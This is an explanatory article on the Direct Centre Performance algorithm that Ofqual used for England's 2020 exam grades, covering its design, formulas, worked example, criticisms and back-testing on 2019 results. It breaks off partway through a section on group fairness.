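# Ofqual's 2020 grading algorithm: the design of the Direct Centre Performance model

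## Why Ofqual adjusted teachers' grades in 2020

The Direct Centre Performance (DCP) model is a statistical method for awarding exam grades when no one has sat the exams. Ofqual, which regulates school qualifications in England, designed it in spring 2020, after the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The model predicted how many students at each school or college would get each grade in a subject, mainly from earlier students' grades there. The exam boards then gave those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

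Students in England normally take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18. GCSE grades run from 9 down to 1 and A-level grades from A* down to E, with U (ungraded) below both scales. Universities make offers based on A-level grades, while sixth forms, colleges and employers look at GCSEs. Four exam boards normally set and mark the papers, and Ofqual checks that a grade represents the same standard across boards and years. For summer 2020, schools had entered students for about 4.8 million GCSEs and 718,000 A levels.

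Ofqual explained its reasoning in a 319-page technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), which it published on the day A-level students got their results. The report is the fullest account of the model and also its designers' defence of it.

### The cancellation and the minister's direction

On 18 March 2020 Gavin Williamson, the Secretary of State for Education, told Parliament that schools would close to most pupils after 20 March and that the summer exams would not go ahead. Ofqual had advised against cancelling the exams. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that September that Ofqual's first choice had been exams with social distancing, its second a delay, and its third some form of calculated grade (House of Commons Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020). Ofqual had also considered a teacher's certificate that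 would not have been meant to imitate an exam grade.

The legal instruction followed on 31 March. In *Direction under s 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*, Williamson (2020) told Ofqual that students should get "calculated results" based on the judgements of their exam centres (the schools, colleges and other bodies that enter students for exams). Ofqual was to standardise the approach across centres, so that a grade meant the same thing wherever a student had studied, and to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Students could appeal only on whether the boards had used the right data and applied the process correctly, and could sit an exam once schools had reopened.

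Much of the later design follows from the clause about the distribution. The clause largely fixed the national totals before teachers submitted any grades, so more generous grades for some students meant either lower grades for others or using the leeway in "as far as is possible". Ofqual could in principle have refused the direction, since by Taylor's account it may decline one that flatly contradicts its statutory duties to keep grades valid, maintain standards from year to year and command public confidence. It accepted this one in a letter of 15 April (Ofqual, 2020).

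### What centres had to submit

Between 1 and 12 June each centre sent its exam board a centre assessment grade (CAG) for every student in every subject, along with a ranking of the students within each grade from strongest to weakest. The CAG was the grade the centre judged the student would most likely have got had the exams gone ahead. Ofqual's guidance for teachers and parents, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), told staff to consider mock exams, homework, coursework and any other record of the student's work. Together, the grades and rankings put everyone the centre had entered in a subject in a single order.

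Two members of staff, including the head of department, had to sign off the judgements, and the head of the centre had to declare that they truly represented the students' performance. Staff were not allowed to tell students or parents the grades or ranks, because Ofqual wanted to spare teachers the pressure. Teachers received no training to a common standard. With schools shut and only a few weeks available, Ofqual could issue guidance but could not bring teachers together to agree on the standard for a B, so two schools with identical classes might in good faith submit quite different grades.

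### Grading students and ranking them

Ofqual's case for adjusting the CAGs depends on the distinction between absolute accuracy, the ability to predict the grade a student will actually get, and relative accuracy, the ability to put students in the right order. The technical report gives the example of an imaginary class of six. The teacher expects one student to get each grade from A* to E, but every student does exactly one grade worse, so the student expected to get an E is ungraded. Absolute accuracy is 0 because every estimate is wrong, but relative accuracy is 1 because the order is perfect. Anyone who knew from another source how many of each grade the class should get could use the teacher's order to get all six results right.

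The example is extreme, and it doesn't show why Ofqual wanted a separate ranking, because each student has a different grade. Suppose instead that a centre submits ten Bs and the statistical evidence supports only six. An exam board that had only the grades could lower all ten or none, but with a ranking it can lower the grades of the bottom four students.

Ofqual drew on earlier studies of estimated grades for evidence that real teachers resemble this imaginary one. About half of teachers' estimates were correct, about a third were too high and about a sixth were too low. The correlation between estimated and actual grades (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship) was between 0.45 and 0.79 in studies before 1998 and between 0.76 and 0.85 in more recent ones. Ofqual also cited Donald Laming's psychological argument that all judgement is comparison, and that people are better at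 comparing one concrete thing with another than with an abstraction, such as the idea of a grade C.

Ofqual had data on 332,300 students who sat GCSE English with one board, AQA, in 2011. Their teachers estimated that 77.2% would get a grade C or above, but 65.2% did. Awarding the estimated grades would have given about 40,000 more students a C or above, at a time when schools' standing depended on that grade.

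This is good evidence that teachers overestimate grades, but weaker evidence that they rank students well. Squaring the correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 shows that the two measures share between 58% and 72% of their variation, so many students could still be in the wrong order. Ofqual read the figures as showing that teachers rank students "within their class with high accuracy". But a correlation calculated over students from many schools also reflects differences between schools, so it can be high even where teachers struggle to separate the students in the middle of one class. Ofqual noted that most of the research concerned predictions for university applications. It also noted some sign that relative accuracy had fallen at A level since recent reforms, perhaps because fewer students now sat an exam halfway through the course. Ofqual promised never to change a centre's rank order, so any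 mistake in that order would affect the grades.

### The grades that teachers sent in

The CAGs turned out to be generous, as feared. The figures below show the percentage of A level entries in England at each grade or higher.

| | A* | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 results | 7.7 | 25.2 | 51.1 | 75.5 | 90.8 | 97.5 |
| 2020 CAGs | 13.9 | 37.7 | 64.9 | 87.0 | 96.4 | 99.7 |

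Without the adjustment, the share of A* grades would have nearly doubled, and the share at B or above would have risen by almost 14 percentage points. The share at A or above had changed by about one percentage point between 2018 and 2019.

Teachers could have produced such totals without cheating. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed afterwards said that they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. They knew that some students have a bad day every year, but not which ones would. Taylor gave the House of Commons Education Committee the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. Each can fairly regard themselves as an A-grade student, but in a normal year 200 of them will miss it. A teacher asked for each student's most likely grade would write down an A for all 1,000. Some students whose most likely grade is a B would do better than predicted,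 but they would offset only part of the loss if past estimates were too high twice as often as they were too low.

Ofqual said its main reason for standardising grades was fairness between students in the same year, and that preventing inflation was a lesser reason. If one centre graded generously and another severely, and the exam boards issued the CAGs unchanged, the second centre's students would lose university places to the first's for reasons unrelated to their work. Ofqual compared standardisation with the ordinary moderation of coursework, where exam boards adjust teachers' marks even after training the teachers. But coursework moderators can look at the students' work, whereas in 2020 centres kept the work and the boards had only numbers.

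### Five aims

Ofqual consulted the public on what standardisation should achieve, and 89% of those who responded agreed with its proposals. It settled on five aims:

1. to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved had they completed their assessments
2. to apply one common approach, within and across subjects, to as many students as possible
3. to protect all students, so far as possible, from systematic advantage or disadvantage, whatever their background or protected characteristics
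4. to be something that exam boards could deliver consistently and on time, and that Ofqual could oversee
5. to be transparent and easy to explain, wherever possible.

After the consultation, Ofqual said that the last of these aims ranked below the others. It also expected the aims to conflict, most sharply within the first. Any method would give some students lower grades than they would have earned and others higher ones. Grades were awarded so that students could move on, so a grade that was too low did more harm than one that was too high, which was a reason to err upwards. The minister's direction, the interests of students in the years before and after, who would compete for the same places, and universities' reliance on stable results were reasons not to. Ofqual chose to hold national results broadly level and to give students the benefit of the doubt in smaller decisions. For instance,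 it assumed that every student would have turned up for every paper.

Ofqual also proposed giving more weight to statistics than to the CAGs. This had less support, with 54% of responses agreeing. Ofqual kept the principle but made an exception for small groups of students, where there are too few past results to predict grades reliably.

### Country, student or centre

Statistics can enter at different levels, and Ofqual considered three.

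The simplest option was to lower every centre's CAGs by the same amount until the national totals matched earlier years. This would have corrected the totals but preserved the most generous centres' advantage. Suppose two centres had equally able students, but one overestimated by a full grade while the other was exactly right. Lowering all grades by half a grade on average would leave the first centre's students half a grade too high and the second's half a grade too low. Ofqual also considered ignoring the CAGs and assuming that students with the same earlier results would do equally well at any centre. It rejected this too, because centres differ in how much progress their students make.

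At the opposite extreme, a model could predict each student's grade from that student's own prior attainment, meaning GCSE results for A-level students and the national tests taken at age 11 for GCSE students. Prior attainment correlates with A-level results at between 0.57 and 0.71, and with GCSE results at between 0.34 and 0.76. Squaring the A-level correlations, as before, shows that prior attainment accounts for a third to a half of the variation in A-level results, clearly less than teachers' estimates do. Such predictions would have been useful only if they overrode the teachers' rankings, and Ofqual judged them too unreliable for that. It added that deciding an individual's result purely from historical data "might be considered akin to profiling".

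The remaining option was to work at the level of the centre. Ofqual would predict the spread of grades for each centre in each subject from past results and prior attainment, without using the CAGs. It would then assign those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them. Prior attainment predicts results better for a group than for an individual, so Ofqual would rely on the teachers' ranking to distinguish between students.

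The profiling objection still partly applies at this level. A student's grade now depended on what earlier students at the same school had achieved, so an outstanding student at a school with a weak record might miss a top grade because the model predicted none for that school. Ofqual knew of this problem. In a written statement from Taylor to the Education Committee, Ofqual (2020) said that it affected about 0.2% of young people's grades, and that the regulator had relied on appeals because it could not tell in advance which cases warranted a change.

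Improving schools were also a difficulty, because Ofqual decided not to project trends forward. It cited an analysis of GCSE results for 2015 and 2016, in which results rose by more than the average national movement in both years at only 0.8% of centres, and fell by more than that in both years at 0.5%. This is a sound reason to distrust a forecast of improvement, but it didn't help students at a school that really had improved if their prior attainment didn't show it.

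### What became of the grades

On Thursday 13 August 2020, students received the A-level results that the model had calculated. Scotland had by then abandoned a similar system, and Williamson had responded by promising English students an appeal based on their mock exams. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August. Williamson phoned that evening to object, and Ofqual took the rules down the same night. By Sunday evening, its board had concluded that using the teachers' grades was the only orderly option left.

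On Monday 17 August, in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) apologised and announced that every student would get the centre assessment grade (CAG) or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. According to the government's guidance page, *Taking exams during the coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (2020), schools and colleges received revised A-level grades on 19 August, and GCSE students got their results on 20 August as planned. The GCSE results already used the higher of the two grades, so no student received a GCSE grade that the model had lowered.

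The government and Ofqual explained the reversal differently. The government's announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020), attributed it to anomalies that Ofqual had not anticipated. Two weeks later, Taylor told MPs that the fundamental mistake had been to believe that the public would ever accept grades awarded this way. Ofqual maintained that people had lost confidence even where the approach was "operating exactly as we had intended it to".

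Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis*, published in December 2020, shows that little of the standardisation remained in the final grades. The final grade matched the CAG for 97.8% of A-level entries, and the share at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. Stacey's *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* (2020) reports that the share of GCSE grades at 4 or above rose by 9 percentage points.

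## How the model turned past results into new grades

The model's full calculation has nine steps. *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), a one-page diagram by the exam board Pearson, condenses them into four stages. Ofqual's technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, works through all nine for an example centre with 35 students taking one A level in 2020. Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020 inc. Annex E* made the same steps binding on the exam boards.

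Nearly all the percentages are cumulative, so the figure for B is the share of students with a B or better. Below, c, p, q and P each have a separate value for every grade k at every centre j.

### Past results and prior attainment

Step 1 calculates c, the share of the centre's past students who reached each grade or better. For most A levels, the model used results from 2017 to 2019, a period Ofqual chose after testing. In those years the example centre had 89 students, who got 6 A*s, 11 As, 21 Bs, 28 Cs, 13 Ds, 6 Es and 4 Us. So c is 6/89 or 6.7% at A*, 17/89 or 19.1% at A, and 38/89 or 42.7% at B.

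If the 2020 students were like the earlier ones, c would be the prediction. Steps 2 to 4 estimate how much the two groups differ, using a prediction matrix, a table that exam boards also use in ordinary years to set grade boundaries. To build one for A levels, the boards take past students across the country who were 18 and had at least three GCSEs, and divide them into ten equal bands by mean GCSE score. Then, for each subject, they calculate the share of each band that reached each grade. In the example matrix, 5,571 of the 15,444 students in the top band (36.1%) got an A*, and 78.6% got an A or better. In the fifth band, 0.5% got an A* and 6.7% got an A or better. For GCSEs, the bands are based on the tests that children take at 11.

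Step 3 applies the matrix to the centre's past students. Of these 89 students, 85 had a usable record of prior attainment, and nine of those were in the top band. At the national rate, those nine would earn 3.2 A*s. Adding the other bands brings the total to 4.4, or 5.2% of the 85. This figure, p, is the share of past students who would have earned an A* if they had done as well as similar students nationally. Step 4 repeats the calculation for the 2020 class. Thirty-one of the 35 students had usable records, and the matrix predicts 2.0 A*s for them, so q is 6.5%.

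The useful figure is the gap between q and p, which measures how much better the new class should do because its GCSE results are stronger. Only two of its 31 students are in the bottom three bands, compared with ten of the earlier 85. Neither p nor q is itself a forecast for this centre, because the centre had been doing better than the national pattern. For instance, 74.2% of its past students had reached grade C, while the matrix predicts 62.6%.

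### The centre's prediction

Some students have no usable record, so Step 5 works out how far to trust the adjustment. The match rate is 85/89, or 0.96, for the past students and 31/35, or 0.89, for the 2020 class. The lower of the two is r. Step 6 then combines everything:

**P = c + r(q − p)**

The model takes the centre's past result and adds the change that its new intake would produce at an average school, scaled down where records are missing. At B, this gives 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%. If nobody at a centre had a usable record, r would be 0 and the prediction would equal the centre's past result.

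| | A* | A | B | C | D | E | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c: past results (%) | 6.7 | 19.1 | 42.7 | 74.2 | 88.8 | 95.5 | 100 |
| p: national pattern, past students (%) | 5.2 | 18.8 | 38.3 | 62.6 | 84.1 | 95.9 | 100 |
| q: national pattern, 2020 students (%) | 6.5 | 22.5 | 43.7 | 68.1 | 88.0 | 97.5 | 100 |
| P: prediction for 2020 (%) | 7.9 | 22.4 | 47.5 | 79.1 | 92.3 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Students at the grade or better | 3 | 8 | 17 | 28 | 32 | 34 | 35 |
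| Ranks receiving the grade | 1–3 | 4–8 | 9–17 | 18–28 | 29–32 | 33–34 | 35 |

The printed example has a few errors, including a count of 91 past students in one place and a value of 19.7% for c at A in another. Recalculating from 89 past students lowers the prediction at A from 22.7% to 22.4% and doesn't change any student's grade.

The formula adds and subtracts percentages, so it can produce impossible results, such as a negative share of A*s at a weak centre with a weaker intake than usual. Ofqual told the boards to replace anything below 0% with 0% and anything above 100% with 100%. If a prediction was higher at one grade than at the grade below, the boards used the higher figure for both.

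Step 7 converts the percentages into numbers of students. 47.5% of 35 students is 16.6, which rounds to 17, so 17 students get a B or better. The first three students in the teachers' order get an A*, the next five an A and the next nine a B. The rest follow in the same way, down to the student ranked 35th, who is ungraded.

### Imputed marks and national boundaries

These grades were still provisional. Thousands of centre predictions, each rounded to whole students, would not add up exactly to the national results that the boards were aiming for, so the boards needed a way to decide who should move up or down. Step 8 gives every student an artificial mark for this purpose:

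**Imputed mark = 100 × [k + (P(k) − (rank − 0.5)/n) ÷ (P(k) − P(k+1))]**

Here k is the student's grade as a number, from 6 for A* to 0 for U, and n is the size of the class. P(k) is the centre's prediction for that grade, and P(k+1) is its prediction for the grade above. Each grade covers 100 marks, so the notional boundary for a B is 400. The fraction places the student within the grade.

The student ranked 17th of 35 is 47.1% of the way down the class, calculated by subtracting 0.5 from the rank and dividing by 35. The predicted Bs run from 22.4% to 47.5%, a band about 25 percentage points wide, so this student falls within the B range by less than 0.4 of a point. The student's mark is about 401, compared with about 413 for the student ranked 16th and about 392 for the student ranked 18th, who is at the top of the Cs.

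In Step 9 the boards pooled the marks of all students with usable records, from every centre and board. They set each boundary at the mark where the share of students reaching the grade came closest to a national prediction for the subject. If the B boundary rose to 405, the student ranked 17th would drop to a C and the one ranked 16th would keep the B. If it fell to 390, the student ranked 18th would gain a B.

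The 17th student would be the first to drop a grade because the centre's record and intake gave it 16.6 places at B or better, which was rounded up to 17. At a school entitled to 17.4 places, a student with the same rank would have had a safer mark. Ofqual had to choose somebody, and picking the students nearest the boundary is better than picking at random. But how close a student is to the boundary depends on the school's percentages, not on any of the student's work.

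The boards skipped the national adjustment in subjects where 500 or fewer students had usable records, and awarded the teachers' grades outright in subjects with fewer than 100 entrants. Ofqual had already decided that GCSE French and German were graded too severely compared with Spanish, so it raised their national predictions by one percentage point at grade 4 and two at grade 7.

### What happened to the teachers' grades

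The formulas don't use the CAGs. The boards used them to join the separate rankings within each grade into one list, but after that, CAGs had no effect on results in any class too large for the small-class rule. If the example centre had submitted 35 A*s, or 35 Cs, in the same order, its students would have received the same results. There were narrow exceptions at GCSE. CAGs helped to place the in-between grades in subjects awarding the new-style GCSE for the first time, and a separate procedure applied to very large centres for some grades in English language and maths.

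This made the model immune to inflated grades, which was a strength. In emails from August 2020, published by the education newspaper Schools Week, Ofqual gave the ministry examples, including a private college that had submitted an A* for 76% of its chemistry students when 34% of its earlier students had got one. The model gave that college no advantage over a school that had graded honestly, but it also disregarded the honest school's careful judgement of each student's standard once it had the rank order. Ofqual's media briefing on the eve of results day stated that "every grade is based on teachers' judgements", but for most classes the model used only the teachers' ranking.

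It also meant that a centre with its past results and rank order could have come close to working out its own grades. An earlier version of the rules, *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020*, left the annex of formulas blank under an embargo. Ofqual explained in a letter to the Education Committee that publishing the full method before results day might disclose results early.

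The calculation excluded private candidates, who had entered through a centre without being taught there in the usual way, so that they could not take a grade from one of the centre's own students. The exam boards then returned each private candidate to the rank order. If the students ranked immediately above and below had the same grade, the candidate received that grade. Otherwise, the candidate received their centre assessment grade (CAG), limited to the range between those two students' grades.

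The student ranked last of the 35 was ungraded because four of the 89 earlier students had failed, though the teacher might have put that student down for a C. The stronger intake cut the predicted share of fails from 4.5% to 3.1%, but 3.1% of 35 is still just over one student. In a class of 35, the last student notionally failed whenever the predicted share of fails was above 1.4%, the equivalent of half a student. With an unchanged intake, two failures among the 89 would have been enough.

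### The school's record as a limit on the student

Critics raised this general complaint before anyone had seen a grade. On 5 August Kate Green, Labour's education spokesperson, wrote to Gavin Williamson that students would be "judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit". She added that the method would penalise rapidly improving schools. Her letter is among the emails that Schools Week published. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) later argued on moral grounds that the algorithm failed to recognise each student as an individual with achievements of their own.

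In *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, Stinson (2022) objects that the model could not predict an A* at a school that had never produced one, whatever the student's own record.

Taken literally, this is slightly too strong. Suppose the example centre had no past A*s, so that c at that grade is 0. A stronger intake could still make the prediction positive, and a prediction of 0.5 A*s would round up to one. But a single brilliant student could not raise it that far in a class that otherwise resembled its predecessors. The matrix gives even a student in the top band only a 36.1% chance of an A*, so that student would add at most 0.361 to the prediction, whatever the size of the class. The class would need at least two such students to get one A*. Otherwise, the student could get an A* only if the national boundary fell far enough, which depended on results elsewhere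 in the country.

### Ofqual's replies

Ofqual's technical report stresses that a student's own prior attainment never dictated their grade, because the model used prior attainment only to compare groups. This addresses the worry that poor GCSEs might lower someone's A-level grade. Green and Stinson, however, were complaining about the school's past results, which the model did apply to individuals once it had shared out the predicted grades. Using prior attainment only for groups made matters worse for a brilliant student at a weak school, because it diluted the best evidence in that student's favour across the whole class.

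*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a paper on AI in education, argues that even if the algorithm had passed a test of fairness between groups, it would have reproduced any biases behind past results, because its premise was to award grades according to historical performance. Ofqual partly conceded this. It expected existing gaps between groups to carry over from previous years and aimed not to widen them.

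Ofqual defended its treatment of improving schools by noting that only 0.8% of centres had beaten the national change in both 2015 and 2016. The same analysis classed 90% of centres as stable, and another 8.5% had gone up and then down, or the reverse. Ofqual considered projecting only upward trends but rejected the idea because students at those schools would benefit from an improvement that might not have happened, and national results would rise. When Ofqual consulted on ignoring trends altogether, 45% of respondents agreed and 29% neither agreed nor disagreed.

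But an improving school can lose out even if nobody expects it to improve further, because the model averages several years. If 30% of a department's students got a B or better in 2017, 30% in 2018 and 60% in 2019 under a new head, c is 40%, assuming classes of equal size. If the 2020 students have similar GCSE results to those of 2019 and are just as well taught, a third of those who deserve a B or better will miss it. The formula corrects for changes in students' prior attainment but not for better A-level teaching. This school also wouldn't count among the 0.8%, which had to improve two years running. Using 2019 alone would have helped it, but would have made every other prediction depend on a single year's class.

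Stinson separates the question of who is to blame from the question of where the fault lies, and argues that the fault can lie in the choice of problem, the data, the design of the algorithm, the building of the model or its use. Stinson finds no fault with the data, since every school's results were included and exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. Stinson instead faults the model for forcing individual grades to follow a school's record too closely. Ofqual's two replies defend the way it used prior attainment and its refusal to guess at trends. Neither reply answers Stinson's objection, because the constraint can be unfair even if both of those choices were right.

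Stinson gets two details wrong, though. Stinson describes a model based on the past relationship between teachers' grades and exam results at each school. Such a model might have lowered a generous school's grades by its usual margin and still given an outstanding student a top grade. The DCP model did not use that relationship, and Ofqual had no comparable set of past CAGs on which to test a model that did. Stinson also thinks the designers probably never considered that a talented student might turn up at a historically weak school, but emails show that the ministry, Ofqual and the exam boards were discussing this possibility by 6 August, a week before results day.

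Their answer was to allow appeals. If a centre showed that a few of its students were "atypical", Ofqual's rules allowed the board to give those at the top of the rank order their CAGs. Those further down could receive their CAG if it fitted the order, or otherwise the highest grade that did. Appeals therefore relied on teachers' grades, which the model had set aside. The boards planned to phone centres with especially odd results the day before students received them, but the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the boards, wanted ministers to stress that successful appeals would be "rare and exceptional cases". The ministry had drafted a line saying that the process "will" particularly benefit talented pupils at schools with poor past results. Ofqual asked it to change "will" to "might", which it said its lawyers thought really important.

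## How the model performed when tested on 2019 results

Ofqual and the exam boards had no 2020 exam results to check predictions against, so in April and May 2020 they tested the models they were considering on 2019 results. They predicted each student's 2019 grade from earlier years' data and compared it with the grade the student actually got. For A levels, the past results came from 2016 to 2018.

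*Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* describes the test. Every model used the same national data and had to reproduce the real national totals for the subject. The main measure was the exact-match rate, the share of students whose predicted grade matched their actual grade. Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked the students at each centre by their actual exam marks. This gave every model a perfect ranking, apart from ties.

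### Years of history

Using more years of results makes the average steadier but less recent. Ofqual had to decide how many years to use before it chose a model, because some teachers wanted to consult their centre's past results when deciding CAGs and needed to know which years would count.

Ofqual compared the DCP model with a basic regression on marks, using one, two and three years of results. The DCP model became more accurate with a second year of results, and usually a little more accurate with a third. The regression's accuracy showed no clear pattern as years were added. On 15 May Ofqual announced that it would use three years for A levels. For GCSEs it would use two years if students had first taken the reformed exam in 2017 or 2018, and one year if they had first taken it in 2019.

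A levels had kept the same grades throughout the reforms, so Ofqual could combine old and new results. GCSEs had switched from letters to numbers, and for most of them the 2019 test could use only one year of new-style results. Adding a second year raised GCSE accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, but Ofqual could not test the effect of a third. With more results available in 2020, Ofqual expected the model to do slightly better that year.

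### The 11 candidates

All 11 candidates gave out grades in rank order. They differed in how they predicted each centre's spread of results.

Five used regression on marks. Ofqual first converted marks from different boards and years to a common scale up to 1,000, on which an A-level B began at 700 and an A at 800. A typical version of the model was:

**Mark = β₀ + β₁ × prior attainment + γ × centre's past results + centre effect + error**

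Here β₁ is the number of marks associated with an extra unit of prior attainment, and γ is the equivalent for the centre's past results. The centre effect raises or lowers the marks of everyone at a centre that does better or worse than the other terms predict. The model predicts a mark for each student, pools the marks within the centre and reassigns them in rank order. The boards could then set national grade boundaries much as in an ordinary year.

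Three candidate models used regression on grades to estimate each student's chance of reaching each grade, then added up the chances across the centre. For example, ten students who each had a 30% chance of an A or better would give the centre three such grades.

The remaining three were versions of direct centre performance (DCP). One was the standard DCP model. Another carried forward the average and spread of a centre's marks instead of its grades. The third, which Ofqual called DCP Modified, put less weight on a centre's history when the centre had few past students.

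Ofqual compared the candidate models on four A levels and four GCSEs, chosen to cover large and small subjects of different kinds. The table shows exact-match rates, in per cent, for the two DCP versions that reached the final round and the strongest regression models that were run at both A level and GCSE.

| | Standard DCP | DCP Modified | Best regression on marks | Best regression on grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
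| A level biology | 65.7 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 65.3 |
| A level French | 50.0 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 51.2 |
| A level drama | 52.9 | 53.8 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| A level religious studies | 56.7 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 58.2 |
| GCSE English language | 74.7 | 74.8 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| GCSE maths | 74.0 | 74.2 | 67.7 | 71.4 |
| GCSE history | 56.3 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
| GCSE music | 39.4 | 40.7 | 39.8 | 40.1 |

Ofqual described the DCP approach as performing consistently better than the alternatives, but this is too favourable to standard DCP, the version it chose. The best regression on marks beat standard DCP in five of the eight subjects, though never by more than 1.7 points. Standard DCP clearly beat the regression only in GCSE English language and maths, but each of those subjects has over 700,000 entries. DCP Modified performed better than standard DCP in all eight subjects.

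The practical case for the DCP model was stronger. The boards had to run the method for up to 157 qualifications at once and get consistent answers. A regression needs a separate fitted model for each subject, and some of the models failed to converge (the software never settled on an answer). One of the regressions on grades was excluded at GCSE for this reason. The DCP model needed only tables and arithmetic, took far less computing and was easier to explain to schools. With accuracy so close in most subjects, these were good reasons to prefer it to regression. Ofqual chose standard DCP over DCP Modified for a separate reason, equality.

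### Accuracy by subject

Ofqual then tested standard DCP on 55 A levels and 22 GCSEs. These are some of the results for all centres, which differ slightly from those in the first comparison.

| | Students | Exact grade (%) | Within one grade (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A level history | 47,044 | 67.9 | 98.6 |
| A level biology | 63,580 | 65.0 | 98.1 |
| A level maths | 83,898 | 60.6 | 96.1 |
| A level physics | 36,025 | 58.5 | 95.5 |
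| A level further maths | 13,473 | 49.9 | 88.6 |
| A level German | 2,857 | 42.1 | 87.0 |
| A level Italian | 799 | 26.7 | 75.0 |
| GCSE English language | 706,620 | 74.5 | 99.3 |
| GCSE maths | 719,874 | 73.5 | 99.2 |
| GCSE history | 260,468 | 55.2 | 96.1 |
| GCSE music | 34,049 | 39.3 | 82.5 |

In biology, one of the better subjects, the model gave about 22,000 students a grade they had not got.

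Ofqual's headline figure was that in 51 of the 55 A levels, more than 90% of students were within one grade of their real result. That count excludes centres with fewer than 10 students in the subject. With every centre included, only 41 subjects met this standard, and the 14 that didn't include further maths, German, Polish and Arabic. Ofqual excluded the small centres because it planned to rely more on CAGs for small classes in 2020, which is a fair reason to leave them out of a test of the model. But Ofqual had no CAGs from 2019, so it had no comparable measure of how accurate those students' grades would be.

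Being within one grade is also a loose standard. In 2019, 67.8% of A-level grades were an A, a B or a C, so a model that gave every student a B would have been within one grade about two-thirds of the time. A student can also lose a university place over a single grade.

Accuracy generally fell as classes got smaller. In biology it also fell at centres with weaker past results. Ofqual said this did not disadvantage those centres, because wrong grades were as likely to be too high as too low. That is true of the group as a whole, but individual students could still be disadvantaged by a grade that was too low.

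### The borrowed rank order

Because the test used the correct ranking of students, the errors it recorded came only from the predicted spread of grades. It could not measure the mistakes teachers might make in ranking their students in 2020. Ofqual's technical report discloses that the test used this ranking in place of one from teachers, but calls the occasional tie the "only limitation" of doing so.

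*A cutting re-mark*, Paulden's article in the statistics magazine *Significance*, called the accuracy figures over-optimistic because the algorithm was "peeking" at students' actual rank order. The statistician Guy Nason told the website UnHerd that testing a model with part of the data it is meant to predict gives "a false sense of security". A week before results day, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) had cited Nason's warning that teachers' rankings are uncertain, especially for students in the middle.

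Two academics made similar criticisms in the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the Ofqual interim report*. George Constantinides of Imperial College London said the substitution led Ofqual to overestimate the algorithm's accuracy. Tom Haines of the University of Bath went further, saying Ofqual had picked the algorithm that was "best at cheating". Haines's claim is too strong, because the models were given the 2019 order but not the number of each grade at each centre, and all 11 assigned grades in that order. The perfect ranking probably raised all their scores without obviously favouring the DCP model.

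The size of the effect is hard to know, but an analysis from Cambridge Assessment, an exam-board group, gives some idea. In *How reliable are component grades as predictors of qualification grades?*, Gill (2020) used 2019 data to measure how often a student's grade on one component of a qualification, such as a single exam paper, matched their overall grade. At A level, the average was 55.1%. When Gill reordered the component grades within each centre to follow the true final order, as Ofqual's test had done, the average rose to 70.3%. At GCSE, it rose from 51.6% to 69.4%.

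Gill also shortened a 100-mark GCSE maths paper by removing questions at random. When students' true rank order was supplied, questions worth 19 marks predicted 73.6% of final grades correctly, about the same as Ofqual's 73.5% for the DCP model. Gill concluded that the algorithm was about as accurate as a single 20-mark maths test. Without the true order, the same questions predicted only 40.1% correctly, which shows that a weak predictor can match far more grades when it is given the right ranking. The comparison with the DCP model is rough, because the maths paper was for higher-tier students only and counted towards the grade it was predicting. Teachers, who have known their students for months, may also rank them better than a very short test does.

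There were smaller errors in the other direction. The missing year of GCSE data probably lowered the model's score by about 1.5 points in most subjects, and Ofqual thought that leaving out the special treatment of small classes made some figures too low. Both effects were much smaller than the 15 to 18 points that using the true order added in Gill's data.

Duong complained in *How bad were Ofqual's grades* that Ofqual published the accuracy figures only on A-level results day, although it had tested the model in the spring. Nobody outside the process could therefore evaluate the figures before students received their grades.

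### The comparison with exam marking

Ofqual argued that the model was about as accurate as ordinary marking. It relied on its own 2018 study, which estimated how often an examiner's marks lead to the same grade as a senior examiner's would. The DCP model's exact-match rates fell in a similar range.

The marking study compares how different markers assess the same exam answers. The DCP model has no answers to mark, so its exact-match rate instead measures how well a centre's past results predict its current ones, given a perfect ranking of students. Ofqual acknowledged that the comparison assumes the centres' rank orders are correct.

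*CAGs rule OK*, a post published by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, compares the two kinds of figure for individual subjects. It puts the share of exam grades that are wrong at one in four on average, which makes the 2019 results a "wobbly" benchmark. This counts in the model's favour, because even an excellent judge of students' ability would fail to match many of those grades.

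But the test largely protected the model from marking errors. If lenient marking had moved a student up the 2019 order, the model moved the student up too, because it took its ranking from the same marks. Teachers' rankings could not have reflected those errors. The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* called the test "rather weak" for this reason. Ofqual's comparison therefore made the model look better than it was.

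### Testing for unfairness between groups

Ofqual put standard DCP and DCP Modified through a further test, to see whether their errors depended on the kind of students a centre had. It covered GCSE English language, maths, history, geography and music, and A level biology, French and religious studies. The regression was:

**Y = α + βX + γZ + e**

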